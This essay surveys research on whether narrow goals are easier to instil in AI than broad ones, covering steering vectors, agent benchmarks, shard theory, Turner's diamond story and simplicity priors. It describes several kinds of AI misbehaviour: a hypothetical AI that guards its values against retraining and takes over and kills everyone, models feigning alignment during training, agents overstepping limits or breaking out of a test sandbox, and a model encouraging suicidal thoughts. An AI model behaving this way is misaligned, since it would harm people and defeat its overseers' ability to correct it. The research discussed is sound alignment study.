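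On new questions, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, almost exactly as much as on the questions Raj used to choose the settings. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the increase depended on the learned direction. But preserving abilities was harder. With the 1-point limit, Raj found no usable setting in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 passed both the behaviour and ability tests on new data. With the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 passed.

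Steering did some damage where the limits did not apply. With the 3-point settings, scores on school mathematics problems fell by about 10 points on average, although the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Steering also worked less evenly when the models wrote freely. On a scale from 0 to 4, flattery scored 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. The models invented facts slightly more often whichever way Raj steered them. Even in this small setting, the narrow goal of changing one behaviour and "nothing else" is hard to achieve.

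The results also vary by concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work found small average effects and low reliability on several datasets. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found that steering works better when the model's states for the two kinds of example are well separated. This suggests that a concept is easier to convey when the model already represents it cleanly, and concepts with shorter descriptions are not necessarily represented more cleanly.

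Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a related method to study how firmly models keep to the character their developers gave them. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and found a direction in the models' internal states that separates the usual helpful assistant from the other roles. Conversations about a model's own nature, or with emotionally vulnerable users, moved the models away from the assistant. One model moved so far that it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers kept the models' states within a normal range along this direction, the models gave harmful answers less often, including under jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a new character, and lost no ability.

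Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the intended character. By Kovarik's test, these models do not yet care robustly. But bounded tasks such as coding kept them in character, which gives some support to those who favour limited jobs. The evidence concerns conversation topics and fairly small models, so it is only a hint about what a narrow goal would do for a much more capable AI.

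### What models do with incomplete instructions

By 2026, the best models follow clear instructions well, even on long tasks, but they are much worse at meeting unstated requirements. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user whose online checkout keeps timing out asks an agent to add a feature that retries the payment. The project's records show that customers have usually already paid when the timeout occurs, so an agent that does only what it was told will charge them twice.

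Liu and colleagues built 64 programming and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. The user's first instruction covered at most two of them. Success rates for eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with these instructions than with complete ones, and four attempts with feedback did not close the gap. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, rather than as a full specification, added 16 to 34 points to their score for the share of requirements met. In many failures, the agent overlooked the available evidence or did not use it. One common failure was to fix the fault the user had reported but miss the rule behind it.

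*EComAgentBench* (2026) reports a smaller gap in shopping tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met 88.1 per cent of the requirements stated in the customer's request, but only about 70 per cent of those it had to infer from the customer's profile or ask about.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of unclear goals separately from those of unclear limits on what agents were allowed to do. They ran five models on 48 tasks using four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it), for 20,160 runs in total. When the goal was vague or missing, agents finished the task 57.2 percentage points less often. When the limits were vague or missing, agents finished only 2.1 points less often but stayed within the limits 73.0 points less often.

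Writers about genies feared this pattern, in which the job gets done but the unstated conditions are not met. But part of the drop has a more innocent explanation. Some of the limits were rules about which files or tools an agent could use, and a careful person might not have guessed them either. The agents also got no answer if they asked. The results of Liu and colleagues are stronger evidence on this point, because every missing requirement could be found.

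These experiments do not refute Barnett, because his claim was about how a model judges outcomes when asked, and they measure what agents do when nobody asks for a judgement. They do show that good judgement on request is not enough to convey a goal, even a narrow one. The jobs were all narrow, but they still came with conditions that the user had not thought to mention.

### The Genie coefficient

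In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan propose measuring the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did. People would have to judge the results, because the standard is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean.

Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of failure. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, fulfills a request literally but in a way the user never wanted, such as buying a coffee plantation when asked for coffee. A "golem" genie does what the user wanted but causes harm in the process, such as by breaking into an airline's database to book a seat on a full flight. Schneier and Raghavan exclude ordinary mistakes, such as giving the wrong quarter's sales figures, and cases where an outsider tricks the AI.

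A model may interpret a small job broadly without doing any harm. The programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. It found the bug, but along the way it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the fault, and set up a local web server to collect measurements.

For the test, Schneier and Raghavan would give agents real tools in a sealed copy of a real system and put a tempting shortcut in each task. Some tasks would have no honest solution. Testers would score the two kinds of failure separately and together, judge each system by its worst behaviour, and weight failures by the harm they would do. They would also run the same model in harnesses that allow it more or less freedom. An agent could avoid every failure by refusing to act or by asking endless questions, so the score would also have to reflect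 whether it did the job. One reader doubted that the copy would stay sealed, since OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment that same month.

The proposal has no formula yet, and a high score would not show whether an agent misread the request or understood it and did something else. Testers could learn more by also asking the same model, in a separate conversation, whether a reasonable person would accept what the agent did. If the model regularly answered that its own shortcuts were unacceptable, describing the goal better would do little to stop them.

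## The shard theory view and its diamond-making example

Shard theory holds that training gives an AI many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each active only in some situations. The theory predicts inconsistent behavior, such as a model calling a shortcut unacceptable in one conversation and taking it in another. Such a model is hard to describe as an agent with one goal. Comparing the difficulty of aiming an AI at a narrow goal and at a broad one assumes that a trained AI has a single goal, and if shard theory is right, that assumption may be false.

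### How reward leaves many influences behind

Pope and Turner published the theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), when Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). They give the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward centre, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Similar situations will then bring up similar thoughts. After many such moments, the person has something like a friendship shard, which affects what they do around friends but not how they fill in a tax return.

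On his website, TurnTrout, Turner breaks the theory into three claims. A trained network computes intermediate facts, such as whether a sentence is about cars. Parts of the network learn to push its decisions one way or another depending on those facts. The network's behaviour is the combined result of these pushes. To predict how someone will act on seeing their mother again, Turner would ask how the last visit went and whether the person is shy or likely to be tired, rather than what their goal in life is. The theory also explains why people care more about those they can see. People mostly learn how to care for a friend while the friend is in view, so that is when the learned habits are most likely to operate.

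In this account, reward shapes how a system thinks, and Turner compares it to a chisel. He objects to treating a loss function as a statement of what the developers want. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't care about lifted paws, but the treat builds a habit that leads to standing. Turner considers it unnatural to translate almost any goal in a complicated world, including picking three flowers, into a loss function. On this view, even if a goal is short to describe, developers still have to do the main work of finding rewards that build the right habits.

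### The argument from human learning

Most of the original evidence for shard theory concerns humans. Turner and Pope think learning within a person's lifetime is better evidence about AI than evolution is. Turner adds that human brains have turned simple reward circuits into values billions of times, whereas evolution produced humans only once. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people's values do not match the training signal, since people care about more than stimulating their own reward circuits. But in this case the mismatch is welcome, because it is how people came to care about one another.

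*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023) gives one reason to think that people learn most of their values. People treasure photographs of their past and the traditions of their region, and neither existed while the human genome was evolving. Critics answer that twin studies show part of the variation in people's biases is heritable. Both could be true, because genes could affect what a person finds rewarding and leave the rest to experience. But the evidence from twins makes it less certain that developers could reproduce human values by copying the learning process alone.

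Pope still recommends repeating the process that produced human values. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, he compares two ways to reproduce a painting. A photograph captures the colours more exactly, but a second painter also reproduces the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, which may matter. Nobody has a full list of what matters in human values, so Pope would rather repeat the process than measure the values and copy them.

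The host, Daniel Filan, asked why developers shouldn't look for a method that could pull an AI towards any goal they chose. Pope doubted that such a method exists. He thinks goals, as far as they exist at all, are products of learning in networks. In his view, people came to believe, by examining their own thoughts, that an intelligent system could have almost any goal, and they did so before anyone understood deep learning. He did not hold this view very strongly. If he is right, though, the usual comparison between narrow and broad goals is misleading, because developers can instil only the goals that some training process naturally produces.

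### Turner's diamond story

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, published in October 2022, works through an example of how ordinary training methods might produce an AI that makes many diamonds. Turner chose diamonds for the same reason as Yudkowsky, to leave human values out of the problem. The story therefore counts as a success even though the AI kills everyone. The AI has to make a lot of real diamonds, rather than pursue something that was merely correlated with them in training, but it doesn't have to make as many as possible.

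Turner warned that he had invented the details and that many of them would be wrong. He also thought powerful AI was more likely to come from language models than from the robot in his story. He wanted to show that the remaining problems look like ordinary research questions.

The AI first learns to predict text, images and other data in which diamonds appear more often than usual. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Turner expects the AI to form a concept of diamond at this stage, because he thinks diamond is a natural abstraction.

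Developers next reward the robot for approaching diamonds. Each reward strengthens whatever computation led the robot there. Because the network can already recognise a diamond, one of the easiest changes for training to make is to add a tendency to approach nearby diamonds. This tendency steers the robot towards typical diamonds without anyone having to write down how pure a diamond must be or which arrangements of atoms count. Turner's AI therefore avoids the difficulty that stopped Yudkowsky's diamond-making program, provided its concept of diamond survives as its understanding of the world improves.

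The same rewards could teach the robot to approach anything shiny. To prevent this, developers swap the diamond for a sapphire, five chairs, a small object or a shiny white object, and penalise the robot for approaching. They could also look inside the network and choose scenes in which only its diamond-detecting feature distinguishes right choices from wrong. Turner puts this stage early, before the robot knows it is in training, so that it cannot pretend to care about diamonds. He expects a few mistaken rewards to do little harm. They might, for example, strengthen a habit of turning round near walls.

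The robot also faces gambles. It is penalised for taking two diamonds for certain and rewarded for taking a 50% chance of five diamonds instead. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so this training moves the AI closer to maximising the expected number of diamonds, at least in similar situations.

The tasks then get harder. The AI wins simulated games of chess and finds its way through difficult mazes, and each task ends with a diamond. Each task strengthens the habits specific to it, such as maze-solving, but every success also strengthens the diamond shard, which comes to dominate. The AI also acquires a shard for seeking power, which is useful in many tasks, and weaker shards for reward and human approval.

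At some point the AI begins to understand itself, because it is still learning to predict what it will observe, and that depends partly on what it will do. Turner compares it to a person who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. If they forget this, they will wrongly predict that they'll walk past the bag without eating any. The AI similarly learns which shards affect which decisions, and how further training would change them.

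An AI that mostly wants diamonds will now try to keep wanting them, because losing interest would lead to fewer diamonds. It tests changes on copies of itself and restores an earlier version if its values shift. Turner thinks it would be better at preserving its values than people are at aligning AIs, because it can read and edit its own network and its successors are modified versions of itself. Meanwhile, it takes over the world's server farms and kills everyone, which removes its competitors.

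Finally, the AI settles its internal conflicts. One part of its diamond shard may push it to look at a nearby diamond when it could spend the time acquiring 100 diamonds elsewhere. If it acquires the 100 first and looks at the nearby one later, it does better by both standards. Turner expects the AI to rewrite itself to remove such inconsistencies, in what he calls a values handshake between its shards. It ends up with a single stable set of preferences in which diamonds have the greatest weight.

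### Why a simple goal may not be easy to form

In December 2022, Turner added a note saying that the story does not produce a diamond maximiser. He thinks it would be "extremely hard and anti-natural" to create an AI that, after reflecting on its own goals, cares only about one simple quantity. In the story, even when everything goes well, the tasks that make the AI capable also give it an interest in power and games. So to get an AI devoted to diamonds alone, developers would have to train it on those tasks and somehow prevent every other interest from forming.

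In the earlier notation, a one-sentence goal has a low S(n), but its A(n) may be very high if the AI must care about nothing else. The strawberry task is even more demanding in this respect, because the AI must copy a strawberry and then do nothing else. An AI that plays games afterward has failed the task, whereas Turner's AI can spend some of its resources on games and still make plenty of diamonds.

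On TurnTrout, Turner calls the move from human values to diamonds a real simplification. He expects it to be harder to tell a convincing story about instilling human values in an AI, though not "fundamentally and unstoppably harder". He thinks it is somewhat easier to instil the goal of making diamonds than the goal of really helping people, if both AIs may also have other interests. An AI devoted purely to diamonds could still be harder to create than one that cares about people among other things.

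He has also written that an imperfect mixture of shards seems acceptable, because the stronger an AI's aligned shards are, the more human welfare counts in its decisions. But in his own story, the AI has a weak shard for human approval and still kills everyone. Partial concern for people protects them only if it outweighs the AI's other interests when the AI makes the decisions that matter.

### Soares's objections and Turner's answers

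Soares responded a week after the story appeared. He first objected that the training would not produce a generally intelligent AI. Training focused only on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards them. If developers added tasks that require thought, the rewards would also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

Turner answered that his plan already included such tasks, since developers can put a diamond at the end of any task that takes skill. He also suggested that rewards could help the AI surpass the people it had imitated by teaching it when to use each skill it had copied. Human experts are often good at noticing what matters in a decision but bad at weighing it, which is why simple statistical formulas can outperform them. Turner agreed that goals unrelated to diamonds would form too. His answer is reasonable if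 the AI only has to care about diamonds a good deal, but he concedes Soares's point about an AI with a single goal.

Soares also expected near-copies of the goal to form, such as an interest in glittering things, in stones cut in certain styles, or in being close to diamonds. Turner asked why these would replace the interest in diamonds when they could exist alongside it. But he accepted that it is hard to form the diamond shard properly, and called this one of the main ways his story could fail. He thought fairly simple measures, such as the decoys, would plausibly be enough.

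One commenter thought consistent mistakes would be worse than random ones. If developers kept showing the AI cubic zirconia by accident, training would steadily move its goal towards the wrong stone. Turner replied that rewards only have to be right in the situations the AI meets before it can protect its own values, not in every imaginable one. This makes the developers' job much smaller, but it doesn't remove the commenter's worry, because the fake diamonds would be among the situations the AI meets.

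Soares's third objection was that reflection might not favour the diamond shard. Many people care about others too much to kill 100,000 of them one at a time, yet could still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this could decide to care about distant people too, or decide that nearby people matter less than they had thought. Reflection also doesn't always preserve the stronger feeling. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but after reflection only the unease might remain.

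Turner answered that an AI motivated mainly by diamonds would reject any change it expected to produce fewer of them. He accepted that reflection could go wrong, but did not think the outcome was beyond understanding. In his view, the person stops mocking the rival group because enjoying the mockery conflicts directly with other strong values, such as kindness. But interests in diamonds and staples compete only for materials, so an AI could satisfy both, perhaps by using different comets for each.

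Soares also complained that making some diamonds was not the problem MIRI had posed. Turner said he had not claimed to solve that problem, and thought MIRI should not have chosen it. He compared his plan to advising someone to use deep learning for computer vision. That advice is useful even though it doesn't explain how the trained network recognises a face.

### Which shards survive reflection

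Turner's answer to the third objection assumes that diamonds still motivate the AI when it considers how to change itself. A commenter on the exchange questioned this, arguing that the parts of an AI that do its planning will also be the first to reflect on its goals. Interests closely tied to planning, such as seeking power or doing science, may therefore have an advantage. The AI might treat its other shards the way a person treats the urge to eat ice cream whenever they see it, as an impulse to plan around rather than a value that should shape its future.

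Another commenter proposed treating reflection as one more training situation, in which developers could reward the AI for concluding that it wants more diamonds. But an AI that can reflect on its goals may also be able to give that answer just to earn the reward.

Turner gives another argument for expecting early values to last, using bananas instead of diamonds. If an AI cares about bananas early in training, it will steer its later training so that it keeps making bananas. He considers this argument reasonably strong but not airtight. The AI would protect a mistaken goal just as firmly, such as an interest in fruit in general, and its makers would find the mistake harder to correct. An AI that protects its goal in this way is not corrigible, whether the goal is narrow or broad.

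The argument also works only if what an AI learns first shapes what it learns later. A commenter on the diamond story doubted that this holds for very large networks. Each update changes such a network only slightly, and training may strengthen every tendency that would have earned the reward, including some that have nothing to do with diamonds. An early diamond shard would then have less of a head start. The commenter thought that how early learning affects later learning in large networks was among the most important things for researchers to find out.

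Human behavior provides some evidence, but it points both ways. One participant in the debate noted that most people in rich countries still have children, although they have contraception and many other interests. Another replied that birth rates tend to fall as education and income rise, and that if they stay below replacement, the number of descendants shrinks towards zero over generations. People can keep an interest for a long time and still give it less priority as they gain the means to pursue others.

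### A network that learned to find cheese

Turner supervised an early test of the claim that trained networks have several context-bound goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network of 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top-right corner, so the rewards were consistent with learning to go to either the cheese or the corner.

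The team then put the cheese anywhere in the maze and studied 5,239 runs in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner at a fork. The network reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time using three distances: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner.

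The effect of straight-line distance is the most informative part of this result. If the network had a single goal that balanced the cheese against the effort of reaching it, its choices would depend on the number of steps rather than straight-line distance, because it cannot walk through walls. But for the same number of steps, the network was more likely to go to cheese that was closer in a straight line. Seeing the cheese nearby seems to have triggered the pursuit, as shard theory would predict. The researchers found mostly consistent results in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in corner regions of different sizes. The three distances leave more than a sixth of the choices unexplained.

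Mini and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the network. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In 11 of them, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the contents of these 11 channels with those from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

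Changing one of the 32,768 numbers was often enough to send the network to a place the researchers had chosen, even past the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top-right corner. To measure control, the researchers averaged the probabilities of each correct move along the path to a target. In 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every move had these probabilities, the network would follow a ten-move path without a pause or wrong turn only about 1.3 per cent of the time with one channel edited, and about 2.6 per cent with all 11. Moving real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

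A second method used steering vectors like those researchers later applied to language models. Subtracting the vector for cheese made the network much less likely to seek cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding the vector for the corner strengthened the pull of the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. The researchers could therefore use this method to shift the balance between the two goals toward the corner, but not toward the cheese.

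The study supports shard theory's description of what training produces, at least in a small network. It also supports Soares's second objection. Reaching the cheese is about as simple as a goal can be, yet the network also learned a very similar goal because nothing in training distinguished the two. Decoys or varied cheese positions might have prevented this, but only if the developers had noticed the ambiguity first. The study provides no evidence about which shards would survive reflection, because the network cannot think about its own goals.

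### Where the theory stands now

Turner stopped writing about shard theory at the end of 2022 and turned to experiments. One critic had complained that it was not really a theory, only a new name for the common assumption that networks are bundles of rules of thumb. The critic also said it ignored how rational agents could arise from such bundles. Turner replied that he had written about that question but had burned out before getting past the basics. In October 2024, he called shard theory "broadly correct" but wished he had called it a frame. He also found it less natural to apply to chatbots than to agents, because it is harder to say what a chatbot's shards are.

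The steering vectors from the maze work have had mixed success. Turner had hoped that they would also raise a language model's scores on standard tests, but an attempt with Google's Gemini failed, and he concedes on his website that he lost a bet about this. The failure shows a limit of the tool, but it provides little evidence about whether the theory is true.

Others accept the theory for present systems but doubt that it will hold for future ones. A commenter on *Shard Theory is it true for humans*, a 2024 review, considers the theory correct for very basic systems trained by reward but leaves open whether larger ones will develop higher-level goals. A reply in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* says that the theory describes the decisions of current language models fairly well, and that these models neither maximise anything nor treat reward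 as their goal. The writer expects both to change as models become more intelligent and reflective. Turner's own story ends similarly, with an AI that has merged its shards into one stable set of preferences.

Experiments on language models also complicate the idea that training in one context mostly affects behaviour in that context. In a podcast interview summarised by Qureshi (2026), the researcher Owain Evans explains that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. A defender of shard theory could say that the training strengthened an influence already active in many contexts. But the theory would be more useful if it could predict how widely an influence will spread.

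Turner is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he worked until September 2025 on making models less sensitive to context. His team trained models to answer a question the same way whether or not the prompt contained an irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion. He has said more recently that he still considers human learning a better analogy for AI training than evolution, but thinks experiments on language models are more relevant than either. He would like both sides to stop arguing from analogies.

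Turner still argues about goals, however. Bensinger has claimed that a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some feat far beyond human ability would almost certainly kill everyone if carried out. On this view, the danger is in the task itself, so even the modest-sounding strawberry task would be dangerous. In an essay from around the beginning of 2026, Turner replies that no AI picks plans at random. An AI that is averse to lying will choose a different plan from one that hates people, even if both have the same job. If the safe plans are less likely to succeed, the outcome depends on whether the AI will accept a lower chance of success. Turner allows that training an AI hard for success might by default make it choose dangerous plans. If Turner's reply is right, two equally capable AIs could be given the same narrow task, and one could do it safely while the other killed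 everyone, because they cared about different things besides the task.

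## How much the length of a goal's description matters

The diamond and strawberry examples rely on the idea that some goals are simpler than others. Computer scientists measure simplicity by the length of the shortest description, so part of the dispute about narrow goals can be settled by arithmetic. But this measure only captures narrowness in the sense of being short to describe. It doesn't account for scope, so even the open-ended diamond goal would count as very narrow.

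### Kolmogorov complexity and the simplicity prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces x:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x },

where U is the machine that runs the program p. A string of a million zeros has a low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use. For a goal, x is the rule that scores outcomes.

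The length of a goal's description depends on the machine, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Any general-purpose machine can simulate any other by first running a fixed translating program, so the lengths on two machines never differ by more than the length of a translator. Mathematicians often ignore this constant. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, is not sure that we can ignore it when asking which goal an AI will end up with. The difference in length between two goals' descriptions could easily be smaller than the constant.

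A simplicity prior gives a goal less probability the longer its shortest description is:

P(g) ∝ 2^−K(g).

If someone wrote a program by tossing a coin for every bit, the chance of producing one particular program of K bits would be 2^−K, so each extra bit would halve it.

Arbital's *Complexity of value* claims that one page of Python could not encode the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves. A page of 3,000 characters holds at most 24,000 bits, so human values would need more than that. If people's values come entirely from their genes, the description need not be longer than the genome, which holds about 6 billion bits. Shard theorists would reject this upper limit, because they think people learn most of their values. For illustration, the calculations below assume a million bits for human values (about 40 pages of Python) and 100 bits for a narrow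 goal.

### Two arguments from complexity

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay about the Outcome Pump, one participant separated two arguments that people often treat as one. One is that complex values are unlikely to arise by chance. Some process gives an AI its goals, and developers don't know how to direct that process towards anything specific. Without direction, it probably favours goals with short descriptions, so the AI is unlikely to end up with human values.

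The other argument is that complex values take more work to specify. The commenter thought Barnett had answered only this argument, by arguing that developers can now specify complex values with little effort. That ability would not help if developers could not influence which goal the AI acquired.

Another participant replied that the argument about chance doesn't depend on complexity, because it rules out simple goals too. A goal of 100 bits has a chance of 2^−100, or about one in 10^30. A goal of a million bits has a chance of 2^−1,000,000, or about one in 10^301,030. Neither will ever turn up by luck, so a narrower goal doesn't help developers who have no control over the process.

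The same participant suggested a version of the argument in which narrowness would matter. Suppose developers can fix b of the K bits in a goal's description, and chance fills in the rest. The probability of getting the intended goal is then roughly

P ≈ 2^−(K − b),

and close to 1 once b reaches K.

| Bits developers can fix | Chance of the 100-bit goal | Chance of the million-bit goal |
|---|---|---|
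| 0 | 2^−100 | 2^−1,000,000 |
| 90 | 1 in 1,024 | 2^−999,910 |
| 100 | close to 1 | 2^−999,900 |
| 10,000 | close to 1 | 2^−990,000 |
| 1,000,000 | close to 1 | close to 1 |

A narrower goal changes the outcome only when developers can fix enough bits for the short goal but not for the long one. Soares's view implies that today's developers are near the top of the table, while Pope and Belrose would put them near the bottom. Both views imply that narrowing the goal achieves little.

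Developers may also control some features of a goal but not others. The first commenter imagined developers who could make an AI more or less ambitious but couldn't choose what it was ambitious about. An AI with human values would probably be ambitious, so making an AI more ambitious might raise the chance of human values by half a bit, a factor of about 1.4, which is useless when a million bits are needed. Making an AI less ambitious could be more useful to the designers of a task AI, because an unambitious AI with the wrong goal may do less damage.

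The formula also counts only exact hits. If 2^m goals would be good enough, the chance rises by a factor of 2^m, and only K − m bits have to be right. *But exactly how complex and fragile?* doubts that every gap between a description and what is truly good would lose everything. The usual examples of such a loss leave some value out entirely and assume that the AI takes over the world and keeps its goal forever. It guesses that values learned from data would still be somewhat wrong but would preserve much more than values written down by hand. If people could tolerate errors in 999,900 of the million bits, human values would be as easy to hit as a 100-bit goal that has to be exact.

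Giving the AI a modest role could also increase m, because many different sets of motives would then be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safe instruction-following depends most on the motives that make an AI reject rogue actions, rather than on its aims for the distant future.

### What the AI already knows

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, objects that these totals measure the wrong thing. A capable AI needs a detailed world model whatever its goal is, so the goal adds only the length that the world model does not already supply. That added length is the conditional complexity K(g | W), the length of the shortest program that produces the goal g given the world model W.

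As Carlsmith explains, Hubinger pictures the goal as a pointer to a concept, something like "go for that". If the AI has a million concepts and numbers each one, a pointer takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. Pointing at "strawberry" and pointing at "what people would endorse" both take about 20 bits, so the difference of 999,900 bits disappears.

Simpler concepts might have shorter addresses. Carlsmith imagines an AI that stores "pleasure" as its 15th concept and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese idea of imperfect and impermanent beauty, as its 125,355th. The first number takes 4 bits to write and the second takes 17. Carlsmith sees no clear reason to expect an AI to store concepts in this order, and thinks any such differences are very small. Even an AI with 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, would need no more than 50 bits for an average address. If each bit takes one parameter, that is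 one twenty-billionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

A 13-bit difference may be large or small, depending on why training favours simplicity. Under the formula for the simplicity prior, a goal that is 13 bits shorter is 8,192 times as likely. But Carlsmith finds it more convincing that training favours simpler algorithms because they free parameters for other uses, which helps the model earn more reward. Freeing 13 parameters out of a trillion would hardly affect the reward.

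A strict simplicity prior also has the strange implication that an AI trained only to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, partly because it ignores the path that training takes. If it were true, the same would apply to an AI trained to pursue a strawberry goal.

Real networks may not follow the formula closely. *How complex are myopic imitators?* analyses program length as a limiting case, but states confidently that its assumptions do not fit current deep learning, which seems to rely more on circuits and interpolation. The figures here follow from the assumptions in the debate, not from measurements of networks.

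### What the 20 bits leave out

Besides "strawberry", a description of the strawberry task has to include copying the strawberry, matching the cells, using a plate and doing nothing else. If the task combines ten concepts from a list of a million, describing it takes about 200 bits, plus a few more to specify how the concepts fit together. If Kosoy is right about side effects, one of those ten concepts has to be the broad one, which makes the safe narrow goal longer than the broad goal. Yudkowsky hoped to use the value-free concept of a big effect instead, but this would only replace one concept in the description with another.

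A better world model also makes unwanted goals easier to point at. Hubinger argues that what matters is how complex the intended goal is relative to rivals that fit the training equally well. Under a simplicity prior, the odds between two such goals are

P(g₁) / P(g₂) = 2^(K(g₂ | W) − K(g₁ | W)).

Suppose the intended goal takes 1,020 bits to describe and a rival goal takes 1,010, which makes the rival 1,024 times as likely. If the AI then learns more about the world and their descriptions shrink to 20 and 10 bits, the rival is still 1,024 times as likely. The developers are no better off, even though the intended goal has become far easier to describe.

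In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gives a simple example of rival solutions. A network learns to sort images into two classes that differ in both colour and shape. When researchers then swap the colours, the network consistently sorts by colour, although shape worked equally well in training. This comes from its inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data just as well.

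An intended goal may have a great many rivals, because an AI with almost any long-term aim could behave well in training so that it can pursue that aim later. Even if each rival is no more likely than the intended goal, together they could be much more likely. If the intended goal has 999 rivals with descriptions of the same length, and only length affects likelihood, the AI has a one in 1,000 chance of ending up with the intended goal. This applies to a goal about strawberries as much as to one about human values, because an AI that wants something else entirely could pretend to want either.

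Some goals may do better than others against these rivals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the goal of predicting the next word accurately is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. That would give one narrow goal an advantage, although Carlsmith doesn't see why predicting the next word should be a much simpler goal than earning reward.

The count of 20 bits also assumes that the AI already has the concept. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that concepts corresponding to what people care about could exist inside an AI and still be very fuzzy. A model that predicts human writing has to represent what people endorse now. It has much less need for a precise concept of what they would endorse if they knew vastly more, because nobody has written from that position. It is more likely to have a precise concept of a strawberry, because its training data includes countless descriptions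 of strawberries.

People's behaviour does not fully reveal what they want, either. A man who loses a game of chess probably wanted to win and made some mistakes. But he would have played the same moves if he had wanted to make exactly those moves and had chosen perfectly, or if he had wanted to avoid them and had always chosen wrongly. Both absurd explanations can be shorter than the sensible one, because they don't need to describe how people make mistakes. A simplicity prior therefore tends to favour them. A few extra bits of information might pick out the sensible explanation, but developers would have to get them from something other than the man's behaviour. An AI that only has to recognise a strawberry avoids this problem.

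### How many examples a goal needs

Training examples can supply the missing bits. Suppose each possible goal is a rule that labels outcomes acceptable or unacceptable, and each rule can be described in K bits. Then there are at most 2^K rules. The learner sees correctly labeled examples and picks any rule that fits them all.

A rule that mislabels more than a fraction ε of cases has a chance of less than (1 − ε)^m of fitting m random examples. This is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any of the bad rules fits all the examples is therefore at most 2^K × e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, the learner needs about

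m = (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. With δ = ε = 0.01, the learner has at least a 99 per cent chance of finding a rule that is right in at least 99 per cent of cases.

| Length of description | Examples needed | Time to label them at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1,850 | 31 hours |
| 100 bits | about 7,400 | 123 hours |
| 1,000,000 bits | about 69 million | 580 working years |

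The number of examples needed to teach a goal grows in proportion to the length of its description, whereas the chance of arriving at the goal by luck shrinks exponentially. Teaching a million-bit goal from scratch takes many examples but isn't hopeless. If the AI already has the concept and needs only 20 bits to pick it out, the broad goal takes no more examples than the narrow one.

Reliability can matter as much as length. If developers will accept only one mistake in a million cases, the 100-bit goal takes about 74 million examples, which is more than the million-bit goal takes at an error rate of 1 per cent. A narrow goal has an advantage if people can accept a fairly high error rate on a limited job, but it loses much of that advantage on a feat like the strawberry task, where one mistake could be fatal.

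The guarantee applies only when the training examples and the later cases come from the same source in the same proportions. The strawberry AI would face distribution shift, where the formula gives no limit on mistakes. Even among familiar cases, the 1 per cent that the AI gets wrong could include the ones that a powerful search would select.

More examples of the same kind also wouldn't reveal that Bensinger's AI has a secret goal of obtaining digits of pi, however short or long the description of the intended goal was.

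### Retargeting the search

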